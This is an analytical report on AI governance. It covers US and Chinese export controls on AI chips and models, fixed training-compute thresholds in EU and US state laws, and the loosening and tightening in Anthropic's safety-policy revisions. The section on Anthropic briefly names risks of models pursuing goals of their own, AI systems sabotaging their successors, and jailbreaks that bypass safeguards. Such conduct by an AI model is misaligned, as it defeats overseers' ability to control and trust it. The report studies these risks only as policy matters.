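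On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would stop selling the H200 in China, although the US government still allowed the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stepped down the week before, amid a scandal connected to a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how national security was changing the company's market.

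#### Remote access

A Chinese company can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes it as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal.

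Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. BIS filed the rule on 16 November and it took effect three days later, while comments are open until 19 January 2027. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless a US company owns the buyer. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

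The same document tightened controls that the administration wanted and finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had already stopped enforcing.

The table below shows how long the restrictions that the government reversed had been in place.

| Restriction | Start | Reversal | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | Non-enforcement announced in May 2025 | 4 months |
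| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Sales allowed again in July 2025 | 3 months |
| Affiliates rule | 30 September 2025 | Suspended on 10 November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Presumption of denial for chips like the H200 | 17 November 2023 | Case-by-case review from 15 January 2026 | 26 months |

These periods overstate the revision lag because they include time when the government still wanted the restriction. The best estimate of the lag for loosening is the 38 days between Trump's decision on the H200 and the new rule. BIS took a year to tighten controls in response to the redesigned chips of 2022, but its remote-access rule took effect three days after filing. These few cases give no sign that the procedure for loosening chip controls is slower than the one for tightening them.

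### Why Trump did not need a unanimous vote

The committee's unanimity rules cover changes to lists of companies: the Entity List, a similar list of military end-users and the list of validated end-users. BIS treats the committee's other proposals, such as changes to the rules on chips, as recommendations.

The controls on the H200 applied to the product and its destination, whoever the buyer was. BIS could therefore change the licensing policy under its powers from the 2018 Act without removing any company from the Entity List. BIS is part of a department whose head the President appoints and can dismiss. Exporters still have to certify that controls on particular buyers do not prohibit the sale, so the new policy did not exempt listed companies from those controls.

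The unanimity requirement may therefore make it harder to lift a restriction on a single company than one on a whole class of chips. Suppose BIS has listed one of a hundred Chinese companies that want to buy H200s. That company could come off the list only if every department on the committee agreed or an appeal succeeded, but BIS could open sales to the other 99 just by issuing a rule.

A president who wants to loosen the controls also has to get officials to approve licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Under case-by-case review, the same written policy can result in many exports or almost none, depending on who is in charge.

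The White House can direct a tightening in the same way. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. The Treasury has no permanent seat on the committee that manages the Entity List. The speed of change in both directions depended more on what the President's closest officials wanted than on any voting rule.

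### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have tried to change both the committee's procedure and the President's freedom to loosen chip controls. The *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* would have let any committee member submit a proposal directly to the committee, instead of waiting for the chair, who comes from Commerce, to circulate it. The 30-day voting period would have started on the date of submission, with a possible 15-day extension to collect more information. The bill would also have confirmed that a majority could add a company to the list, and made a presumption of denial the normal policy for companies added this way.

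The shorter timetable would have applied to removals too. But the bill specified a majority only for additions, so BIS could have continued to require unanimity for removals. The House passed the bill on 9 September 2024, but the Senate did not, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Other bills would restrict loosening directly. The SAFE CHIPS Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in December 2025, would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to deny licences for chips more powerful than those China could already buy. The department could still tighten its rules during that time, so the bill would create a temporary ratchet. H200 exports went ahead in the summer of 2026, so no such freeze was in force by then.

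The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would give Congress time to review and block exports of advanced chips, as it can with major arms sales. This review would slow the loosening of export controls without making it impossible, and how much it restricted exports would depend on whether Congress could agree to block a sale.

Either bill would shift power from the President to Congress. A ban on loosening is a safeguard if presidents are expected to give in to chip companies or trade negotiators, but it could also keep a poorly designed threshold in force after everyone had recognised the mistake. The 2022 limit on data exchange was poorly designed, although its flaw was that it was too weak.

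### The arguments for and against easy tightening

The main security argument is that delaying a restriction can do permanent damage. If the government announced a restriction months in advance, Chinese companies could stockpile chips before it took effect. If listing a company required unanimity, one department with diplomatic or commercial reasons to object could let shipments continue while the others tried to persuade it. By contrast, a company that the committee lists by mistake can get a licence or come off the list later.

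BIS has also defended listings as more precise than other controls. In 2008 it argued that the government could restrict individual buyers with little disruption to other trade, whereas controls on whole countries or products affect everybody. Three commenters from outside the government agreed in principle. On this view, officials who cannot list a dangerous buyer quickly will resort to broader restrictions.

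It is harder to know how well the chip controls have worked. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says they have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but that Chinese developers are finding ways to narrow the gap.

Exporters object that if controls are easy to tighten, the United States becomes an unreliable supplier. Commenters in 2008 warned that foreign manufacturers would "design out" American components so that US controls could not interrupt their production. Two commenters asked BIS to let companies complete contracts signed before a listing. BIS concluded that it could not foresee every situation in which this would be wise, so it left the committee to decide case by case.

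One commenter, a former government employee who had worked on export licences, thought that much of the intelligence behind the decisions was outdated or of poor quality. The commenter wanted the committee to use only intelligence that the Director of National Intelligence had certified, and asked whether it would be less than two years old. BIS replied that such limits might exclude reliable information. This is true, but a listed company still has to persuade every department on the committee to change its mind about evidence the company may not be allowed to see.

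Huang made a broader argument against chip controls in April 2026, telling an interviewer that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The H200 case gives this argument some support. By the time China approved the first deliveries, James judged that Nvidia was already too late because Chinese manufacturers had captured the market. But the Chinese government was also restricting imports to build up its own industry, so Nvidia might have lost many of these customers even if the United States had never restricted its sales.

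The government and Nvidia both worry about decisions that are hard to reverse. The government cannot get a chip back once it has reached the wrong buyer, and Nvidia may not win back a customer that has moved to a Chinese supplier. The loss of the chip is more certain because it happens with the shipment, whereas a customer may come back if American chips are good enough.

### Chips that have already left

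The United States can stop future chip shipments, but it cannot order a foreign data centre to return the chips it already has. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that legitimate data centres that complied with the regulations did not have to stop using their existing chips.

The remote-access rule is meant to influence what such data centres do. A data centre that was already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence if it wants to continue. If it continues without one, it will "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against an operator that needs new American chips every year or two, and much weaker against one that has all the chips it needs, at least until they become obsolete.

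BIS also requires a licence if a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after receiving its chips. This requirement applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. Recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt because BIS thinks they do not pose the same threat. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on these rules, considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of existing data centres contestable. Even if BIS is right, its position can make it risky to use the chips for certain customers, but cannot undo training already done on them.

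### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of export controls. It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 23 of the 40 that involve AI. The prohibited technologies include large models trained on what the government calls core data, and high-performance agents for defence and other sensitive uses.

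荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, sets out the proposed thresholds. China would restrict a model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

An agent could also fall under the restrictions if, for example, it can choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90 per cent accuracy and reliably combine several of them.

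The controls would apply to transferring the technology or installing a restricted model on computers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, with the model kept on the developer's own computers. This distinction makes the rules easier to tighten later, because China could cut off a foreign customer's access to an online service but could not retrieve a model the customer had installed.

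The draft also exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks among the top ten models, but its developer has published its weights, so the new rules would not restrict it in practice. ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, would not qualify because it remains closed.

The exemption for published weights partly reflects the fact that no export control can recall them. It also lets a developer permanently free a model from the controls by publishing it, and developers may want to do so before the final rules arrive. Chinese officials plan a simplified licence for exports of open-source technology, which might, depending on its terms, let them stop later releases before the exemption applies.

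China began tightening its controls before the draft became law. Exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while the public had until 15 November to comment. BIS also puts restrictions into effect before it considers comments on them. But China's temporary requirement is milder than the controls it proposes. China's commerce ministry says that the revision is routine and that the ministry has added and removed items since 2001, but all 40 proposed changes that Global Times describes are additions.

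## What happens when a compute threshold stays fixed?

China's draft export controls would cover any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The EU, California and New York also use training computation to decide which models face extra rules. None of them had changed its threshold by early December 2026, but a fixed threshold's effect still changes over time. The rule tightens as computation gets cheaper and more developers cross the threshold, but it also loosens as better training methods let developers build equally capable models without crossing it.

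### Counting the computation

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It measures an amount of work, whereas the chip limits in US export controls are based mainly on speed.

One can estimate training compute from the hardware or from the size of the model and its training data. An H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. For the second method, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under 10²⁵, while a model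 with 120 billion parameters trained on the same data would need just over 10²⁵.

After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers spend more computation on improving the model, so the law has to specify how much of this counts toward the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) asks companies to count everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests don't count, nor does computation that improves the model only through what the developer's staff learn from it.

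The Commission can revise this list, which has much the same effect as changing the threshold. Doubling the amount developers must count, for example, would be equivalent to halving the threshold. Such guidelines can change quickly. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission's consultation paper suggested a figure of 10²² for deciding whether a model is "general-purpose" and therefore subject to basic duties such as documentation. The final guidelines, less than three months later, used 10²³. No rule in force changed, because the first figure was only a proposal, but the Commission clearly can change a number by a factor of ten.

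### What developers must do above each threshold

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | European Commission, by delegated act |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents | State legislature |
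| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties, plus published safety protocols for large developers | State legislature |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ | Report training and safety tests to the federal government | Secretary of Commerce |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of an open-source model then also loses its exemption from some of the basic duties. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that these rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15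 million, whichever is higher, and can have a model recalled from the market.

In California, anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy the model. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

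President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second for data centres. In theory, a data centre at that threshold could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

### Who can change the number?

The EU AI Act's Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It sets the same test for raising and lowering the threshold, whereas the Commission's powers over high-risk uses make tightening easier than loosening. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given capability takes less computation, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because ordinary developers can afford runs that once only leading developers could.

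The Commission can also exempt individual models that the threshold wrongly covers. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception because it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold.

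The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk at any time, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which it can update by delegated act. A developer has to wait six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must present new reasons, so the process favours tightening.

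California has no comparable power to add or exempt individual models. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the department must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature must adopt any change, including to the threshold, as Regulatory Oversight points out.

California considered faster ways to update its definitions and rejected them. According to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. The governor vetoed it in 2024. In July 2025, SB 53 would still have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). By September, the committee reported, the bill's supporters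 had dropped this provision to satisfy its opponents. Yet the state's own expert report on frontier AI, quoted in BCLP's *From veto to victory*, had recommended thresholds that were "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification". The Attorney General could have used the power to loosen the rules as well as tighten them, but companies probably worried more about tightening.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's original bill applied to a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. The final version instead uses California's definition of a covered model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that revenue now determines which developers count as large.

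Dropping the cost test matters more each year. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $200 million now and the price falls by 30 per cent a year. After two years they would cost $98 million, and the original rule would no longer cover a model of that size, even though nobody had amended it. The final version, which has no cost test, would still cover it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act. A department can normally use such a power to fill in details, but not to change a number set in the statute.

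The federal threshold was the easiest to change. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how the Secretary of Commerce could replace the figures in Biden's executive order after consulting other officials. But the President could also revoke the whole order with a signature, and Trump did so on his first day in office, before anyone had changed the figures.

### Why hasn't the EU changed its threshold?

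In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update the threshold for AI models with systemic risk by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). In July, MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that independent experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice for these models also wanted a higher threshold. Later that month, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote that the Commission would brief member states in September on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted to reduce the burden on their own companies, but this was not simply industrial lobbying, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of AI safety, also supported revising the threshold.

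The Commission then did very little in public, and by April 2026 it still hadn't committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months. The Digital Omnibus amended much of the Act in July but left the threshold at 10²⁵.

More than 22 months after France's request, the compute threshold had not changed. A delegated act can take effect without new legislation, so the procedure can't be the reason. The part of the Act that officials can change on their own has changed more slowly than the parts that require legislation.

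One possible reason is that companies want a predictable threshold, because they plan large training runs many months in advance. This is a good argument against lowering the threshold suddenly, since a company could face new duties for a model it has already started to train, but a weak argument against raising it, which would only remove duties. If predictability were the Commission's main concern, it could have raised the threshold at once and announced any future reduction well in advance.

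California's delay is easier to explain because the department's first report isn't due until 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed no report. If the department recommends a change, legislators can't act on it until more than a year after SB 53 took effect.

### How a fixed number drifts

Suppose a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs $20 million today, the price of computation falls by 30 per cent a year, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. Efficiency here means the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of computation. After t years, a developer can match today's model with

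10²⁵ / 3ᵗ operations.

| Years from now | Cost of 10²⁵ operations | Operations needed to match today's model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | 10²⁵ | $20 million |
| 1 | $14 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.7 million |
| 2 | $9.8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.1 million |
| 3 | $6.9 million | 3.7 × 10²³ | $250,000 |
| 4 | $4.8 million | 1.2 × 10²³ | $59,000 |

The second column shows the rule becoming tighter. A $10 million training run is well below the threshold today but can cross it in two years. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of this "scope creep" in SB 53, which was meant to cover well-resourced companies at the frontier. California's revenue test limits the effect, because a small company that crosses the threshold still avoids the most demanding duties. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply regardless of revenue.

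The third column shows the rule becoming looser. After two years, a run of about 1.1 × 10²⁴ matches the earlier run of 10²⁵, so a developer could produce an equally capable model using about a ninth of the threshold. After four years, the equivalent run would barely exceed 10²³, the level at which the Commission begins to consider a model general-purpose. If efficiency only doubled each year, the equivalent run would still fall to 1.1 × 10²⁴ in a little over three years, instead of two.

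Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the number of operations adjusted for better algorithms. To keep covering the same level of capability, a lawmaker would have to divide the threshold by three every year. The rule would then cover more and more developers, because reaching the lower threshold would also cost less.

Inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, also loosens the rule because it isn't part of training. A reasoning model can do better on a hard question by using more of it to work through the problem before answering. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then lets it reason for 50 times as long about each question. The model may become much more useful, and perhaps more dangerous, but it stays below the EU threshold.

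The law counts some later improvements. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. In the EU, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. As fine-tuning becomes more efficient, people can change a model more without reaching that level.

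Over time, a fixed threshold covers more large models that are no longer exceptional and misses more small models that are highly capable. Because the tightening and loosening affect different models, they don't cancel each other out.

Whether the misses matter depends on the purpose of the rule. Someone who wants to regulate only the frontier may not care that a model in 2028 can match one from 2026, because the leading models will be far ahead by then. But if the 2026 model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the 2028 model can too, and more people can afford to build it. The EU's presumption refers to the most advanced models and California's definition to the frontier, so both laws are better suited to regulating only the frontier. California's legislators found in the text of their law that models behind the frontier might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and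 that "additional legislation may be needed at that time" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### How many models are above the thresholds?

The research organisation Epoch AI counted 24 AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) tested its forecasting method against this count and got 23. It then projected the count to the end of 2028.

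| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 165 | 306 |
| 10²⁶ | 81 | 148 |

The growth rates in the forecast imply a median of about 45 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2025, 77 at the end of 2026 and 117 at the end of 2027. These are projections from data that stop in 2024. They also cover models worldwide, while the EU's rules apply only to those that companies offer on its market. Still, without any amendment, the EU threshold would cover seven times as many models in 2028 as it would have in 2024.

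This growth makes the EU's method of correcting mistakes harder to use. The Act treats a successful rebuttal as exceptional. The Commission could examine every objection carefully with 24 models above the threshold, but with 165, of which perhaps half are far from the frontier, it would have to either process dozens of objections or leave the extra duties on companies that legislators never meant to cover.

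### Should the number go up or down?

Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would roughly halve the number of models it covers at the end of 2028, from 165 to 81 on the median forecast. It would also exempt models that are more capable than their training compute suggests. If efficiency triples every year, a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 matches one of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Lowering the threshold would keep such models covered but would also cover many harmless ones, so no single threshold can correct both problems.

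The best way to combine them under the present Act would be to raise the threshold and use designation to cover dangerous models below it. This requires the Commission to be ready to designate models. In February 2026 it gave low priority to the criteria for doing so, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) covers the same document. Its headline lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities, and the article adds that it was uncertain whether low priority meant no action that year. The Commission can already designate models under the existing criteria, but if it raised the threshold before updating them, it would loosen the rule without preparing the tool meant to make this safe.

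### Is training compute still a good trigger?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using compute to identify models that deserve closer examination. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's capabilities until training is at least partly complete. A regulator can also count operations more easily than it can measure danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" but useful as a first filter. Capability tests can then determine which safeguards a model needs.

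On this view, a somewhat outdated threshold does limited harm as long as crossing it leads mainly to notification and testing. It does more harm when it triggers heavier duties, because a developer can tolerate filing an unnecessary form more easily than running an unnecessary security programme. The EU therefore has more reason than California to keep its threshold current.

California's instructions to its Department of Technology also favour compute thresholds. The department has to prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Developers probably could not apply a capability test before training, so the department is more likely to recommend a new compute threshold than a new kind of test.

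The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that this is partly because better data, new model designs and other improvements can increase capabilities without more computation. In March 2025, the paper placed 10²⁵ operations at the frontier and 10²⁶ above it, but a year later so many developers were approaching 10²⁵ that this level no longer distinguished the leaders.

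In early 2025, Caputo thought that pretraining might be running out of good data and that companies were turning to reasoning models instead. If so, regulators could no longer judge a model's capabilities by the size of its training run. He expected many more companies to reach the frontier because they would not need enormous pretraining runs.

Part of this argument is now out of date. Caputo thought the EU threshold would miss the new sources of capability unless someone stretched the meaning of "cumulative" computation "quite far". The Commission did roughly that in July 2025, when it told developers to count the computation used for synthetic data and other work after pretraining. It did not include the computation a finished model uses to answer questions, so his point about inference still stands.

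His prediction about new competitors has less support so far. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Both are among the largest developers, and their leading models are almost certainly above 10²⁵, so the threshold covered the right companies in these cases. But the evidence is biased, because the EU requires developers to report serious incidents only for models it classifies as systemic risks. If a smaller model below the threshold had a similar incident, the Commission might never learn of it.

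Even above the threshold, regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them. Uuk describes a November 2026 open letter in which the Future Society and other groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' declarations, including those about computation. Compute is easier to check than risk, but this helps only if someone does the checking. A developer at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a reason to find a counting method that gives 9.9 × 10²⁴, and the guidelines leave room for disagreement about which experiments only informed its staff and so don't count.

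A regulator could add a measure that doesn't depend on how efficiently a developer trains its models. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal by the Commission's Joint Research Centre to consider how many people use a model. A model with 100 million users would then attract the regulator's attention however little computation went into it. But developers know the number of users only after release, and the measure would miss a model that a dozen people use to attack power stations.

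## Which way have AI companies revised their safety policies?

AI companies' frontier safety policies use capabilities rather than training compute as triggers, and a company can rewrite its policy without a parliamentary vote. Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The company loosened most of the rules that could have forced it to stop work on a model, and tightened the rules about what it must publish and who may check it.

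### If a model can do X, the company needs Y

Anthropic (2026) describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, the company would not proceed without a specified safeguard. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the policy might require filters that block such help and enough security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what more capable models would require.

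This kind of promise is easy to make early because it requires little until a model gets close to a dangerous capability. Someone who thinks the capability is 20 years away can agree to the promise as readily as someone who expects the capability next year.

A company can loosen a conditional rule in four ways. It can raise the capability threshold X, weaken the required safeguards Y, test for X less often, or stop requiring a model that reaches X without Y to wait. Anthropic's revisions include examples of all four.

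### Eight revisions

The table below follows the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For changes the changelog doesn't describe, it draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. A question mark means the classification is doubtful.

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Class | Stated reason |
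|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards | Loosening | The levels it first chose did not call for ASL-3 |
| | Added a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research | Tightening | Progress might outpace safety testing |
| | Extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six | Loosening | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
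| | Replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from a threshold | Tightening? | Fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious |
| | Replaced detailed ASL-3 safeguards with required outcomes | Loosening? | Safeguards need to adapt as knowledge improves |
| | Dropped protection against some large-scale attacks from ASL-2 | Loosening | ASL-2 models were not yet dangerous enough |
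| | Widened an exception for reckless competitors | Loosening | None in the changelog |
| | Added internal critique and outside expert advice | Tightening | Accountability |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightening | To identify capabilities that need more than ASL-3 |
| | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Loosening | Unnecessary complexity |
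| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Loosening | Theft by employees adds little to the relevant risks |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause | Loosening | A lone pause could let less careful rivals set the pace |
| | Turned its most demanding security standards into recommendations for the industry | Loosening | One company may be unable to meet them alone |
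| | Replaced two AI research thresholds with the higher one | Loosening | Preset levels had proved ambiguous |
| | Removed radiological and nuclear risks | Loosening | None |
| | Added sabotage by AI systems as a risk | Tightening | Models could tamper with their successors |
| | Introduced regular Risk Reports and public safety goals | Tightening | Transparency, and pressure to make progress |
| | Promised to try to match rivals' better safeguards | Tightening | To avoid a "race to the bottom" |
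| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined the AI research threshold as doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Clarification? | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| | Confirmed that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Clarification | Same |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review | Tightening | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | A better match to the threat |
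| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled that steady or slowing progress does not meet the AI research threshold | Loosening? | The threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement |
| | Limited full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all ordinary staff | Loosening | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company |
| | Let reports describe the position up to 30 days earlier | Loosening | Time for more thorough reports |
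| | Required itself to disclose redactions | Tightening | Its previous report had already done so |

Counting the rows would be misleading because the changes are so unequal. The end of the pause commitment matters more than all of version 3.4. Some classifications also depend on which effect one considers more important. For example, a general case that a model is safe requires more of the company than a fixed test, but it is also easier to dispute afterwards.

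#### Changing a rule after missing it

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully complied with the first version of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, which version 2.0 extended to six months. In one area, its tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy required between current models and the next threshold. Version 2.0 removed the sixfold figure because, according to Anthropic, the science was too immature to support it.

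Both changes may have been improvements. The three days made no difference to anyone's safety, and a margin doesn't protect anyone if it can't be measured. But a company that relaxes a rule just after breaking it cannot easily show that it would have relaxed the rule anyway.

#### The security change of May 2025

The only insiders that Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded explicitly were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer covered a skilled engineer who planned to steal a model's weights for money.

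Anthropic called this a minor revision that followed from the threats ASL-3 was meant to address. The main threat was that many people might get help with weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic argued that they were more likely to do so through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably bypasses the model's safeguards, than through stolen weights. This argument is reasonable, but the timing weakens confidence in it. Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month, so it lowered part of the standard just as it had to meet it.

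#### The end of the pause commitment

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this promise in Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, so reaching one did not produce the public alarm it had hoped for. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report by the think tank RAND had called security that could stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading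 models.

Two weeks before the change, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 dropped both the threshold and this requirement, though Anthropic had voluntarily begun to publish reports on the same risk.

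The AI research thresholds were among the main restrictions Anthropic added in 2024 and 2025, when no model was close to reaching them. Anthropic thus set demanding rules for distant capabilities, then relaxed some of them as models got closer. It may have done so because the rules had become hard to follow, which is the kind of retreat precommitment is supposed to prevent. It also may not have known what the safeguards would involve until it tried to build them. Both explanations are probably true, and the changelog cannot show how much each contributed.

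Anthropic did not relax its existing safeguards. It still promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

### Who has to approve a revision?

Under Anthropic's current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as an independent body that holds the company to its mission and whose trustees own no shares in it.

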